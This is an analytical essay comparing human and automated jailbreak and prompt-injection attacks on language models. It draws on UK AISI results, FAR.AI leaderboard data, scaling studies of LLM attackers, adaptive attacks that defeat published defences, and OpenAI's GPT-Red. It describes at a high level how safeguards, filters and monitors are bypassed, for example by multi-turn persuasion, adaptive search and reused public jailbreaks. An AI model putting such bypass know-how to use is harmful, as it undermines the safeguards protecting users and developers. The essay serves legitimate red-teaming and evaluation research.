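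Access may also distort comparisons between the institute's own tests. AISI doesn't state what access it had for each published time. If one developer showed the team how its safeguards worked and another offered only an ordinary account, the team could jailbreak the first developer's system faster even if both had equally good safeguards.

No other team has published times that would allow a conversion. CAISI, the US counterpart, also tested ChatGPT Agent in 2025, but OpenAI describes the exploits CAISI found without saying how many hours they took. CAISI's experts found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A team that knew only software security or only how to attack AI agents could easily have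 discarded the vulnerabilities, so this is some evidence that a mix of skills matters, at least for agents.

AISI's times can rank systems by how long one expert team took to jailbreak them, but they don't measure how much the team's expertise contributed, because AISI held expertise constant. Measuring that would require timing novices on the same systems with the same access.

### Why the team keeps succeeding

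By December 2025 the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. One possible reason is that the team has built up a stock of methods, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a general procedure it can run against new targets. Davies says that whenever defenders made progress over those two years, his team responded with more sophisticated attacks, and he expects this to continue.

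A stock of finished attacks would lose its value quickly, though, because the team reports what it finds and developers use the reports to strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, improved its monitoring by testing it against universal jailbreaks that the institute had discovered. The team's tools and its sense of where safeguards tend to be weak are more likely to carry over from one test to the next. The seven-hour test fits this, because no ready-made attack was enough and the team still found a new one in that time.

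New staff can take over a team's tools fairly easily, but the team may lose an experienced member's sense of where to look when that person leaves. The institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and according to The Star, many of its employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave eventually. Davies led the team through the period of these results, but AISI publishes no turnover figures for the rest of the team. If its times rose after experienced people left, with the targets no harder, that would be good evidence that continuity matters, but nobody outside the institute can check this.

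Experience with a developer's systems does not guarantee success. Four private red-teaming organisations tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026. OpenAI says in the model's system card that its long relationships with them let testers learn its safeguards and refine their attacks across several launches. Testers could also see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were demanding. A jailbreak had to unlock prohibited behaviour, and OpenAI then measured how much of the model's ability it preserved. UK AISI also tested Astra, but the published findings concern the model's own conduct in simulations, so they do not show whether its red team would have done better.

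AISI's perfect record may also partly reflect its freedom to keep trying. A vendor with a 20-hour contract has to report a failure when the time runs out, while a government team with its own budget and an interest in the result can often continue until something works and then report the hours. AISI has not published a limit on how long it will try.

### The record in 2026

The clearest new timing is for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for the model within six hours in April 2026. The Star's figure of about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot almost certainly refers to the same test. In June the team needed only a few hours to jailbreak Fable 5 for single questions, though not for long tasks.

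The times don't really support CNAS's view that these results are signs of a new era in which jailbreaks are easier to find, a change it credits to Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Six hours on GPT-5.5 is close to the seven hours the institute's hardest published test took in 2025, and neither CNAS nor The Star reports that the team used the new method on GPT-5.5. The 2026 tests also concerned cybersecurity, while the long times in 2025 were all for biology. If the team's tools have improved as much as Davies describes, roughly constant hours would mean the safeguards have improved too.

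It is now less clear whether AISI has still broken every system. In February 2026 it reported jailbreaking all the models it had tested, but did not say the jailbreaks were universal. In May, The Star reported "major safety gaps" in every leading model tested, which is even vaguer. Fable 5 counts as broken only if jailbreaks that elicit single answers are included. AISI had not published a second Trends Report by late October, so there is no newer count that uses the original definition.

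The institute may also be losing access to the systems it is most likely to fail to break. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers reports in September that neither company would let the institute test their new models. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. If the institute can't test the best-defended systems, it could keep its record of breaking every system it tests without showing that it can break those.

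## Controlled comparisons of skill

Measuring skill requires an experiment that changes only the attacker. FAR.AI's leaderboard tests of July 2026 come close, since the random and expert-assembled attacks used the same pool of components and were tested on the same models with the same scoring. Other researchers have varied the attacker's ability more widely, mostly by using language models as attackers.

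### One pool of components, two ways of choosing

The pool held 67 components. Timm and colleagues took most of them from research papers, code repositories and online communities. They then adapted them, because developers tend to patch the exact wording of widely shared attacks. Twenty-three could carry a harmful request by themselves, and the others modified or supported those. The components can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, so either method could try only a tiny fraction.

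A program drew 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer specified 500 by hand, favouring components with a good record and leaving out those that seemed likely to underperform. One person wrote the whole set, although FAR.AI sometimes refers to "experts". Both sets had to cover the 23 core components about evenly, so the red-teamer could not produce 500 versions of a favourite attack. The red-teamer did not tune the set to any particular model.

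| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random assembly | Universal jailbreaks from expert assembly | Expert rate divided by random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | Unknown |

Skill therefore made each candidate about 12 times as likely to work against Grok and about 26 times as likely to work against Gemini. But an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, and someone choosing candidates at random would test about 16 on average before finding one for Grok, and about 56 for Gemini. The red-teamer's choices would reduce both numbers to one or two. That would save a lot of work for a person typing by hand, but it matters much less to someone with FAR.AI's software, which FAR.AI estimates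 could find a jailbreak for either model for under $300.

The ratios also depend on counting only the candidates that clear a 75% threshold. If most random candidates worked on 60% of requests and most of the red-teamer's worked on 80%, the counts would differ greatly even though the red-teamer's attacks were only somewhat better. Scoring errors matter less for the comparison because they affected both sets. The automated scorer missed 23.6% of the answers that people judged real jailbreaks, so both sets probably contained more universal jailbreaks than FAR.AI counted.

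### The same weak points

The two methods' success rates had a correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude from this that expertise made attacks more effective against weaknesses that random assembly had already exposed, but did not uncover different ones.

Their data on individual components support this. The five components that the red-teamer used much more often than the program all raised the success rate. Five that the program used and the red-teamer avoided made almost no difference or lowered it. Much of the skill was therefore in knowing which components to leave out. A program could probably learn much of this from its own results, since 1,000 random trials are enough to show which components help.

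However, the design made a high correlation likely. Both sets used the same components in the same even spread, so the red-teamer could not exploit a weakness that the pool did not reach. Someone free to write a new attack might have found other weaknesses. The correlation also covers only the two models that broke.

Random assembly isn't a good stand-in for a novice either, because the pool already reflected the skill of the people who invented and adapted its components. FAR.AI's baseline test is closer to an attacker with no skill. It sent each of 360 harmful requests ten times without any jailbreak, and counted a request as answered if any reply complied. Gemini answered one request and Grok answered 15. Against these two models, most of the progress from failure to success came from having the toolkit at all. The factors of 12 and 26 measure skill at choosing attacks, so the gap between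 the red-teamer and someone starting from nothing would be wider.

The red-teamer's set of attacks also produced no universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.5, a weak model, even though 77% of the set worked in at least one other domain. The same set had produced ten for biology against the earlier Grok 4.3. The likely reason is a separate filter, because Grok 4.5's interface rejected more than 80% of plain biology requests before the model generated anything, but none of the plain requests about explosives or cyberattacks. The person, the attacks and the underlying model were the same across domains, so whether the red-teamer's skill produced jailbreaks depended on the safeguards in front of the model.

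### Attacks that cannot adjust

FAR.AI left out all adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query the target and adjust to its responses, because running such a search for each combination would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, where fixed attacks tend to stop improving. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* similarly says that a person who can learn from what works would probably find far more jailbreaks.

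Claude Opus 4.8 shows how much this omission can hide. FAR.AI tested it in an earlier round and found no universal jailbreak with either set. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could rewind and try again, completed 57% of its short cyber tasks on the same model with default safeguards. The tasks and success criteria differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole contrast, but a model that resists 1,500 fixed attacks can still be quite easy for an adaptive attacker to jailbreak.

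The leaderboard therefore mostly excluded the kind of skill that UK AISI's team used to develop its jailbreak for Fable 5. A fair test of that skill would give the red-teamer and a novice the same live access for the same number of hours.

Developers have also released newer models since July, including Google's Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both in November 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt obtains help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's model is still the easier target, but these single-attempt rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks.

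### Language models as attackers

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) varied the attacker's ability much more than FAR.AI did. The researchers fine-tuned 22 open models to remove their refusals, so that no attack would fail because the attacker refused to take part, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairings across 29 targets. The attackers used four published methods that imitate human red-teamers, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. For each pairing, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method.

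The study measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, and the rank correlation was above 0.84. More capable targets were harder to break, and success fell rapidly once the target's score exceeded the attacker's.

The researchers describe this with a curve based on log-odds. For a proportion *p*, logit(*p*) = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The capability gap is the attacker's score minus the target's after both have gone through this function:

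δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The predicted attack success rate then follows from

logit(ASR) = *k*δ + *b*

where *k* is how strongly the gap matters and *b* sets the success rate between equals. The median values across targets were *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. An attacker facing a target with the same score should therefore succeed on about 31% of requests. An attacker scoring 80% should succeed on about 71% of requests against a target scoring 60%, and with the scores reversed it should succeed on only about 8%.

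In this study, the target's capability explained most of the variation in how vulnerable it was to attack (R² = 0.83), but in the contest data that Davies presented it explained just under 10%. The two results can be reconciled. Panfilov and colleagues included very small models, and a wide range of capability makes a trend easier to see. They also left four early Llama models out of that fit because these resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of intensive safety training. This exception fits Davies's argument that a developer's investment in safeguards matters more than capability. Capability probably sets a rough baseline for how well a model resists attacks, and a developer can move its model far from that baseline.

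Among the subjects in MMLU-Pro, the attacker's success was most closely related to its scores in the social sciences, in which the researchers include psychology, philosophy and health. Scores in science and mathematics were less closely related. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion and psychological insight may help an attacker. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, similarly describes successful jailbreaks as mostly social engineering and pressure, with more exotic techniques adding marginal gains.

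This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Models that do well in one subject usually do well in the others, so all the correlations were high and the differences between them are hard to interpret. A multiple-choice psychology test doesn't measure persuasion. The four attack methods also relied heavily on persuasion and framing, which would favour persuasive attackers. A study that used software exploits might well have found that technical knowledge mattered more.

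### How far this carries over to people

Panfilov and colleagues extend their curve to people by assuming a human attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. With the median values, this attacker would succeed on about 31% of requests against an equally capable model and about 11% against a model scoring 95%. They forecast that human red-teaming will become less effective as models pass human capability.

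A single academic score is a poor measure of human jailbreaking skill. A professional red-teamer may do no better than a novice on an academic test and still be a far better attacker. Skill also varies too much between people for one number to represent it, and the average of a mixed group is a poor guide to how well its best attackers perform. *The Attacker Moves Second* points out that open contests attract everyone from highly skilled attackers to beginners, and that beginners and spammers may account for most of the attempts.

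Unlike the simulated attackers, people also learn across attempts. Panfilov and colleagues started each attack afresh for every harmful request, and they note that a person who discovers an exploit on one request can reuse it on the next. UK AISI's team has carried exploits over from one system to the next, and it could still break GPT-5.5 in 2026. The forecast may still be right for a person who uses only ordinary persuasion, but skilled teams build tools and use models themselves, so their capability is not fixed.

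General capability does not fully explain success, even when the attackers are language models. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models the same instructions to attack nine targets in ten-turn conversations. For each attacker, they counted how many of 70 harmful requests led to the highest harm score. DeepSeek-R1 reached that score on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71%, but Qwen3 235B reached it on only 13%.

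Qwen failed largely because it often revealed its strategy to the target, against its instructions, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Among the more successful attackers, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini tended to stop once they had a harmful answer, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. Unlike Panfilov and colleagues, the researchers had not removed the attackers' own refusals, so some of these differences reflect willingness to attack as well as ability. The equivalent traits in human teams would be persistence and discipline, which a test of knowledge would not measure.

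The target mattered at least as much as the attacker. Across all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a maximally harmful answer to 2.9% of the requests, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-V3. If the only target had been a model like Claude 4 Sonnet, the best and worst attackers would have been hard to tell apart.

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) compared 92 participants, half self-rated novices and half self-rated experts, who tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a fake news story. They could make as many attempts as they liked. Experts got more detailed answers and tended to succeed in more ways, while some novices failed every time. Letting participants use ChatGPT to help write their prompts made no statistically significant difference.

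The experts did better partly because they skipped attempts that were bound to fail, much like FAR.AI's red-teamer. About 85% of the novices began by making the harmful request outright, compared with 24% of the experts, and this never worked. But the novices' prompts were more varied, and one approach they came up with on their own worked at least once for every participant who tried it. Experts mostly adapted known jailbreaks, so experience may have limited the range of approaches they tried.

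The study is only modest evidence about professional red teams. Someone who rates their own knowledge at six out of ten may not be an expert, and participants could stop whenever they wanted, so the experts may have just tried harder. GPT-3.5 was also a weak target by today's standards. A program that kept rewriting the participants' failed prompts got 729 of 766 (95%) to work, which suggests that persistence could make up for most of the skill that participants lacked.

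### When skill hardly matters

Skill made almost no difference against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a recent Chinese open-weight model that FAR.AI tested in May 2026 through the developer's own API (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every harmful request that the researchers made plainly, but three attacks had success rates of 98% to 100% in every domain tested, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks.

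The easiest attack was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers reused it unchanged. It took about 15 minutes and worked on all the requests. The other two attacks took about 45 and 150 minutes and required more control over the model's input, but each worked on 99.6% of requests. The extra effort and access therefore did not raise the success rate. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were still useful.

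FAR.AI describes the attackers as low-skill, but it does not report recruiting any beginners. "Low-skill" refers to the skill the attacks require, and a novice might need longer than FAR.AI's researchers did for the two attacks they developed. The low-skill label is safest for the public jailbreak, because using it required only finding and copying it. Copying the 30 public jailbreaks that failed on Fable 5 in the June tests took no more skill, so whether copying was enough depended on the target.

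### How the value of skill depends on the target

FAR.AI's counts fit a simple model in which expertise multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a constant factor. Against Grok 4.5, the odds were 63 to 937 for a random candidate and 385 to 115 for one of the red-teamer's, about 50 times higher. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, they were 18 to 982 and 231 to 269, about 47 times higher.

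So the red-teamer's skill had almost the same effect on both models, even though it multiplied the yield by 12 against Grok and by 26 against the other model. The yield against Grok started at 6.3%, so a 26-fold rise would have taken it above 100%. The curve from Panfilov and colleagues has the same form, since adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

If the factor is 50, the benefit of skill varies with the target as follows.

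| Chance that a random candidate works | Chance that an expert's candidate works | Gain in percentage points | Average candidates to first success, random and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99.96% | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 50% | 98% | 48 | 2 and 1 |
| 12% | 87% | 75 | 8 and 1 |
| 1.8% | 48% | 46 | 56 and 2 |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.05 | 100,000 and 2,000 |

Almost everyone succeeds against a target as weak as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so skill makes little difference there. The gap in success rates between experts and novices is largest when a random attack works about one time in eight, and Grok 4.5 is fairly close to that rate. Against a very strong target, both fail in any short test, but the expert would need 98,000 fewer attempts to reach a first success. Skill therefore matters most against strong targets if the attacker can keep trying, and a brief test won't show this advantage.

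This also affects how to interpret the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If a random candidate had a 0.001% chance of working and each of the red-teamer's candidates was 50 times as likely to work, their 500 candidates would have only about a 22% chance of producing at least one success. FAR.AI's test can't distinguish that case from one in which expertise gave no advantage.

The factor of 50 is a rough estimate from one person and two fairly weak models. For Gemini, sampling error alone gives a range of about 28 to 77, assuming the candidates are independent. The factor may also be smaller for strong targets. If a developer has trained its safeguards on every component in a public pool, an expert gains no advantage by choosing well from it. An attacker then has to invent something or adjust to the target's responses. The June tests of Fable 5 suggest that this is already true of the best-defended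 models, because ready-made jailbreaks failed and a newly developed one worked.

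## Human experts compared with automated attacks

FAR.AI's red-teamer easily outdid a program that chose at random, but random choice is a low standard. In 2024, human experts also did much better than automated attacks built to search for jailbreaks. By 2026, OpenAI had trained an automated attacker that far outperformed people in one kind of test.

### People against six automated attacks

The best-known early comparison comes from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) commissioned experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of a small Llama 3 model through a chat interface. Most of the testers had worked on at least three leading models before release. Each had at most 30 minutes per harmful request, though up to three people could try the same one. The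 study compared them with six published automated attacks, run with default settings. The 240 requests came from HarmBench, a standard test set.

| Defence | Human success rate | Six automated attacks combined | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (from the developers' own tests) | 16.5 minutes |

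The combined figure favours the automated attacks because it counts a request as broken if any one of them broke it. Even so, people did better against every defence.

The same team tested "unlearning", a form of training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. The testers tried to recover answers to 43 biology questions whose answers could help someone make a weapon. They succeeded on about 17 more questions than the best single automated attack (39.6 percentage points) and about 11 more than all six automated attacks combined (25.6 points).

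The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and found 30 minutes too short for these questions, so Li and colleagues removed the limit and stopped after 240 hours in total. The testers spent about five and a half hours per question, compared with at most an hour and a half per HarmBench request, but their success rate was still lower than against any of the other four defences. The researchers suspect that the testers needed more knowledge of biology. If so, skill at jailbreaking only partly made up for that lack of knowledge, although the questions and grading also differed between the two tests.

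### A reversal of rank

Automated attacks succeeded less often against CYGNET (0%) than against RR (8.3%), but human attackers succeeded more often against CYGNET (70.4%) than against RR (51.7%). A developer who chose between them on the automated results would have picked the one that people found easier to break.

The most likely reason is that the automated attacks had only one turn, while about 92% of the successful human jailbreaks on HarmBench took more than one. A model's behavior after a refusal doesn't affect a single-turn attack. Testers reported that RR started producing gibberish once something triggered it, and they then had to restart or go back to an earlier point. With CYGNET, they could often continue after a refusal.

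Practice may also have contributed. The testers' comments suggest that they attacked RR before CYGNET, and one tester described a method for LAT that they had not thought of when they worked on CYGNET. People learn between targets, so the order of testing can change the ranking. CYGNET's developers reported its 0% figure and may have used different standing instructions for the model, so Li and colleagues warn against comparing that figure directly with the human one.

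Only this pair changed places, but the size of the differences is a more general problem. RR and LAT were less than two points apart against the automated attacks and almost 24 points apart against people. These automated tests could identify a very weak defence such as DERTA, but they were little help in predicting which of the others would withstand human attackers.

### Were the machines just badly equipped?

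People had many turns while the automated attacks had one, and human testing cost orders of magnitude more, so the study doesn't show that people have an ability that machines lack. Some of the automated attacks also work less well now. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) tested two of the six on current AI agents, where they often do worse than making the harmful request directly, probably because the text they add looks suspicious.

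Machines can also carry on long conversations, as the ten-turn attacks in Hagendorff and colleagues' tests showed. More direct evidence comes from a 2025 test of Circuit Breakers, a defence from the same paper as RR and CYGNET. An automated attack that adapted to the defence succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests tried. It had more access than Scale AI's testers, since it could use the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. But the result shows that a machine could break this type of defence, and the low automated figures from 2024 mostly reflected weak attacks.

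### Twelve defences retested

That result is from *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. They retested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly protect against jailbreaks. The other ten protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model processes, such as an email or a web page, and the victim is usually the model's user. This difference affects how far the results apply to jailbreaks, but both kinds of defence had the same weakness in their original tests.

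| Type of defence | Defences retested | Success of the adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% or more for three, 71% for PIGuard |
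| A hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 95% for MELON |

Spotlighting is a defence that marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) reported in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that it cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%. They tested it on 1,000 documents, but all of these contained variations on one simple attack that told the model to reply with a keyword. The researchers recognised that an attacker who learned the model's instructions could easily get around the simplest version of their method, which a fixed set of documents can't test for.

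In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested their defence more widely. It runs an agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since something other than the request must have prompted them. They tried four attacks on three models and reported an attack success rate of 0.32% on GPT-4o for a version with an added prompt defence. But all four attacks existed before MELON, so none was designed to get past it.

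### What the adaptive attacks added

In the retest, researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defence. One was a search in which a language model kept rewriting the most promising attempts in response to feedback. Another used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model on what succeeded. For RPO, they also tried a method that uses the target's internal calculations.

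The original papers used different models and tasks, so their figures aren't a clean baseline. *The Attacker Moves Second* also includes results for a fixed, ready-made attack on the same systems as the adaptive search. These tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks and may come across planted instructions.

| Model and defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
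|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini, MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 |

This is the strongest evidence that weak elicitation inflates robustness figures, because the model, the defence and the tasks stay the same within each row. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a researcher who used only that attack could have added a useless defence and reported perfect protection.

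The search took little effort for a computer. It had a limit of 800 queries per scenario and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. In the reinforcement-learning attacks, the attacker had 32 sessions of five tries for each example. The medians in the table leave out scenarios that the search never broke, so they somewhat understate the effort. They also leave out the hours a team of specialists spent building the attacks. The researchers set out to test whether each defence could withstand a well-resourced attacker, not to measure how hard it was to break.

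The attacks that used more effort also had more access. For example, the search could see the filters' confidence scores, and the reinforcement-learning attacker received a description of the defence. The two effects can be partly separated for MELON on Llama 3.3 70B. The fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time, while the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% with full details of it. In this one case, adding adaptation first raised the success rate by 53 percentage points, and then adding knowledge of the defence raised it by another 19.

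The paper's conclusions are a little too harsh on some of the defences. Its headline result for Spotlighting, a rise in attack success from as low as 1% to over 95%, doesn't hold for every model, since the fixed attack already worked 28% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also conclude that defences based on prompts offer no improvement over an undefended model. That is right for Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. The search's results vary a lot between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but with 80 scenarios the drop is probably real. A defence like this can make attacks harder even though it falls far short of its developers' claims.

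### The human contest

The researchers also ran an online contest with 40 challenges, over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They did not tell participants that defences might be in place. Participants typed their attacks into a web page and watched how the agent reasoned and acted. Every challenge was beaten by at least one participant. There were 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

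Most submissions still failed. No more than 2.4% succeeded against MELON on any model. These rates are hard to interpret because the scoring rewarded short attacks, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting trimmed versions. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. This difference more likely arose because different people were submitting, or because they refined working attacks more often, than because Spotlighting helped the attackers.

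The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. People broke all of them, and the search broke 69%. However, a scenario counted as broken by people if any one of them succeeded. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time, so a large group of fairly poor attackers could get a nearly perfect score.

Individual results were much closer. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. This comparison has its own problems, because people spent more effort on some scenarios than on others and the search had only one run at each. The researchers think several independent runs would have helped the search considerably.

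So by late 2025 an automated attack could match a persistent contestant but not a large crowd. The crowd's advantage may have come from variety as much as skill. When the researchers reviewed the automated search's successful attacks, they noticed no completely new strategies.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI had described the same limitation earlier in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, which explained that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that didn't work. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacking model meant to do better.

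OpenAI trained GPT-Red, which started as a copy of GPT-5.5, to attack a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. It rewarded the attacker for each valid success and the defenders for resisting attacks while still completing their tasks, so each side had to keep improving. The group mattered because early versions trained against a single defender tended to settle on a narrow type of attack. The training used about as much computing as OpenAI uses for the same stage of its recent GPT-5 models, according to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026).

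OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025. It reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios and people on 13%, with GPT-5.1 as the target.

These results don't necessarily reverse the 100% and 69% from the earlier contest, because the two human figures measure different things. The 100% pools everyone's best efforts, while Wallace and colleagues describe the results behind the 13% as average attack success rates, which include all the weak attempts. The human figure could have been much higher if OpenAI had counted a scenario as broken whenever any contestant succeeded. GPT-Red is better than a typical contest entry, but the test doesn't show that it beats the best people.

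The tests with ordinary GPT-5.5 help explain the lead. When GPT-5.5 could not try its attack on the target, it did about as well as the human contestants. It did much better once it could query the target and revise its attack, and GPT-Red's special training raised the success rate further. In a related experiment with another attacking model, revising one attack over many queries worked better than using the same number of queries for unconnected attempts.

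Training mattered most on hard tasks. OpenAI had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 try to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios, using the same tools. The two models made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. This resembles the pattern in FAR.AI's data, where skill makes little difference if almost any attack works. The test was small, with three runs of each attacker, and the target was fairly weak.

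GPT-Red also found a type of attack that was new to OpenAI's team, although other researchers discovered it independently at about the same time. In a live trial, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

### A strong attacker can also flatter a defence

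OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in a user's own message, then worked on the resulting GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate warrants the same caution as the near-zero rates of 2024 and 2025, because the model had trained against the attacker that tested it.

Tests with less familiar attacks gave lower scores. On sets of attacks from whole scenarios and types of successful attack that OpenAI had held back from training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set. These examples were deliberately hard, so GPT-5.6 would resist a larger share of ordinary attacks. GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of attempts when it could adapt to GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios. That is an improvement, but an equally capable attacker that used different methods might succeed more often.

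GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks saved from the 2025 contest. But those attacks were fixed, and their writers had never seen GPT-5.6. Many defences that passed fixed tests have later failed, so we can infer very little from this result about what the same people could do with a few hours on the new model.

### Replacing skill or multiplying it

Automation can now replace much human work when someone has defined the scenario, the goal and the rule for success. Prompt injection suits automation well because a program can often check whether the attack made the agent send an email or delete a file, which gives the attacking model a clear signal to learn from.

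Jailbreaks are often harder to score because someone has to judge whether an answer about a virus or an exploit would help an attacker. An automated attacker trained on a poor judge's scores learns to raise them without achieving anything useful, as one did in *The Attacker Moves Second* by repeating a phrase many times. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red on jailbreaks, scoring them against written criteria, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it has had less training on these and on attacks over several turns. Its lead over people in prompt injection therefore may not hold for the long jailbreaks that UK AISI's experts develop.

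People still choose what to attack. OpenAI's staff built GPT-Red's scenarios, decided what it was allowed to change and added checks to reject invalid attacks. Wallace and colleagues point out that a person may find a new scenario or class of attack that GPT-Red never considers, and OpenAI still uses human and outside testers. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which an AI agent runs the tests and a person sets the strategy. Contest participants who automate their attacks tend to do better than those who work by hand.

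For now, automation mostly makes experts more effective at jailbreaking, and it has begun to replace the skill of writing individual prompt injections. UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, for example, runs largely by itself, but specialists needed months to develop it. Experts' work has shifted from writing attacks to building systems that write them and checking the results.

This could widen the differences between red teams. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers the model too dangerous to release, and few outside teams could afford to train their own. An outside vendor may have testers as skilled as OpenAI's and still find fewer weaknesses because its automated attacker is weaker.

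## What contests show about who succeeds

In a contest, many people attack the same models under the same rules. If the same people keep winning, their success probably depends on something lasting about them rather than mostly on luck, which would produce new winners each round.

Suppose 500 people with equal skill enter two contests and put in equal effort. Each person in the top ten of the first contest has a 10 in 500 chance of making the top ten of the second, so the expected overlap is 10 × 10 / 500 = 0.2 people. The chance of at least one repeated name is about 18%. A much larger overlap means some advantage carried over, although that advantage could be free time as easily as skill.

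### The same names every week

The best data for this test come from a contest that Gray Swan and UK AISI held in March and April 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by getting an agent to reveal another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and that over 62,000 attempts succeeded. The scenarios came out in four weekly waves. Participants scored one "break" for each scenario they beat on each model, and repeats earned nothing.

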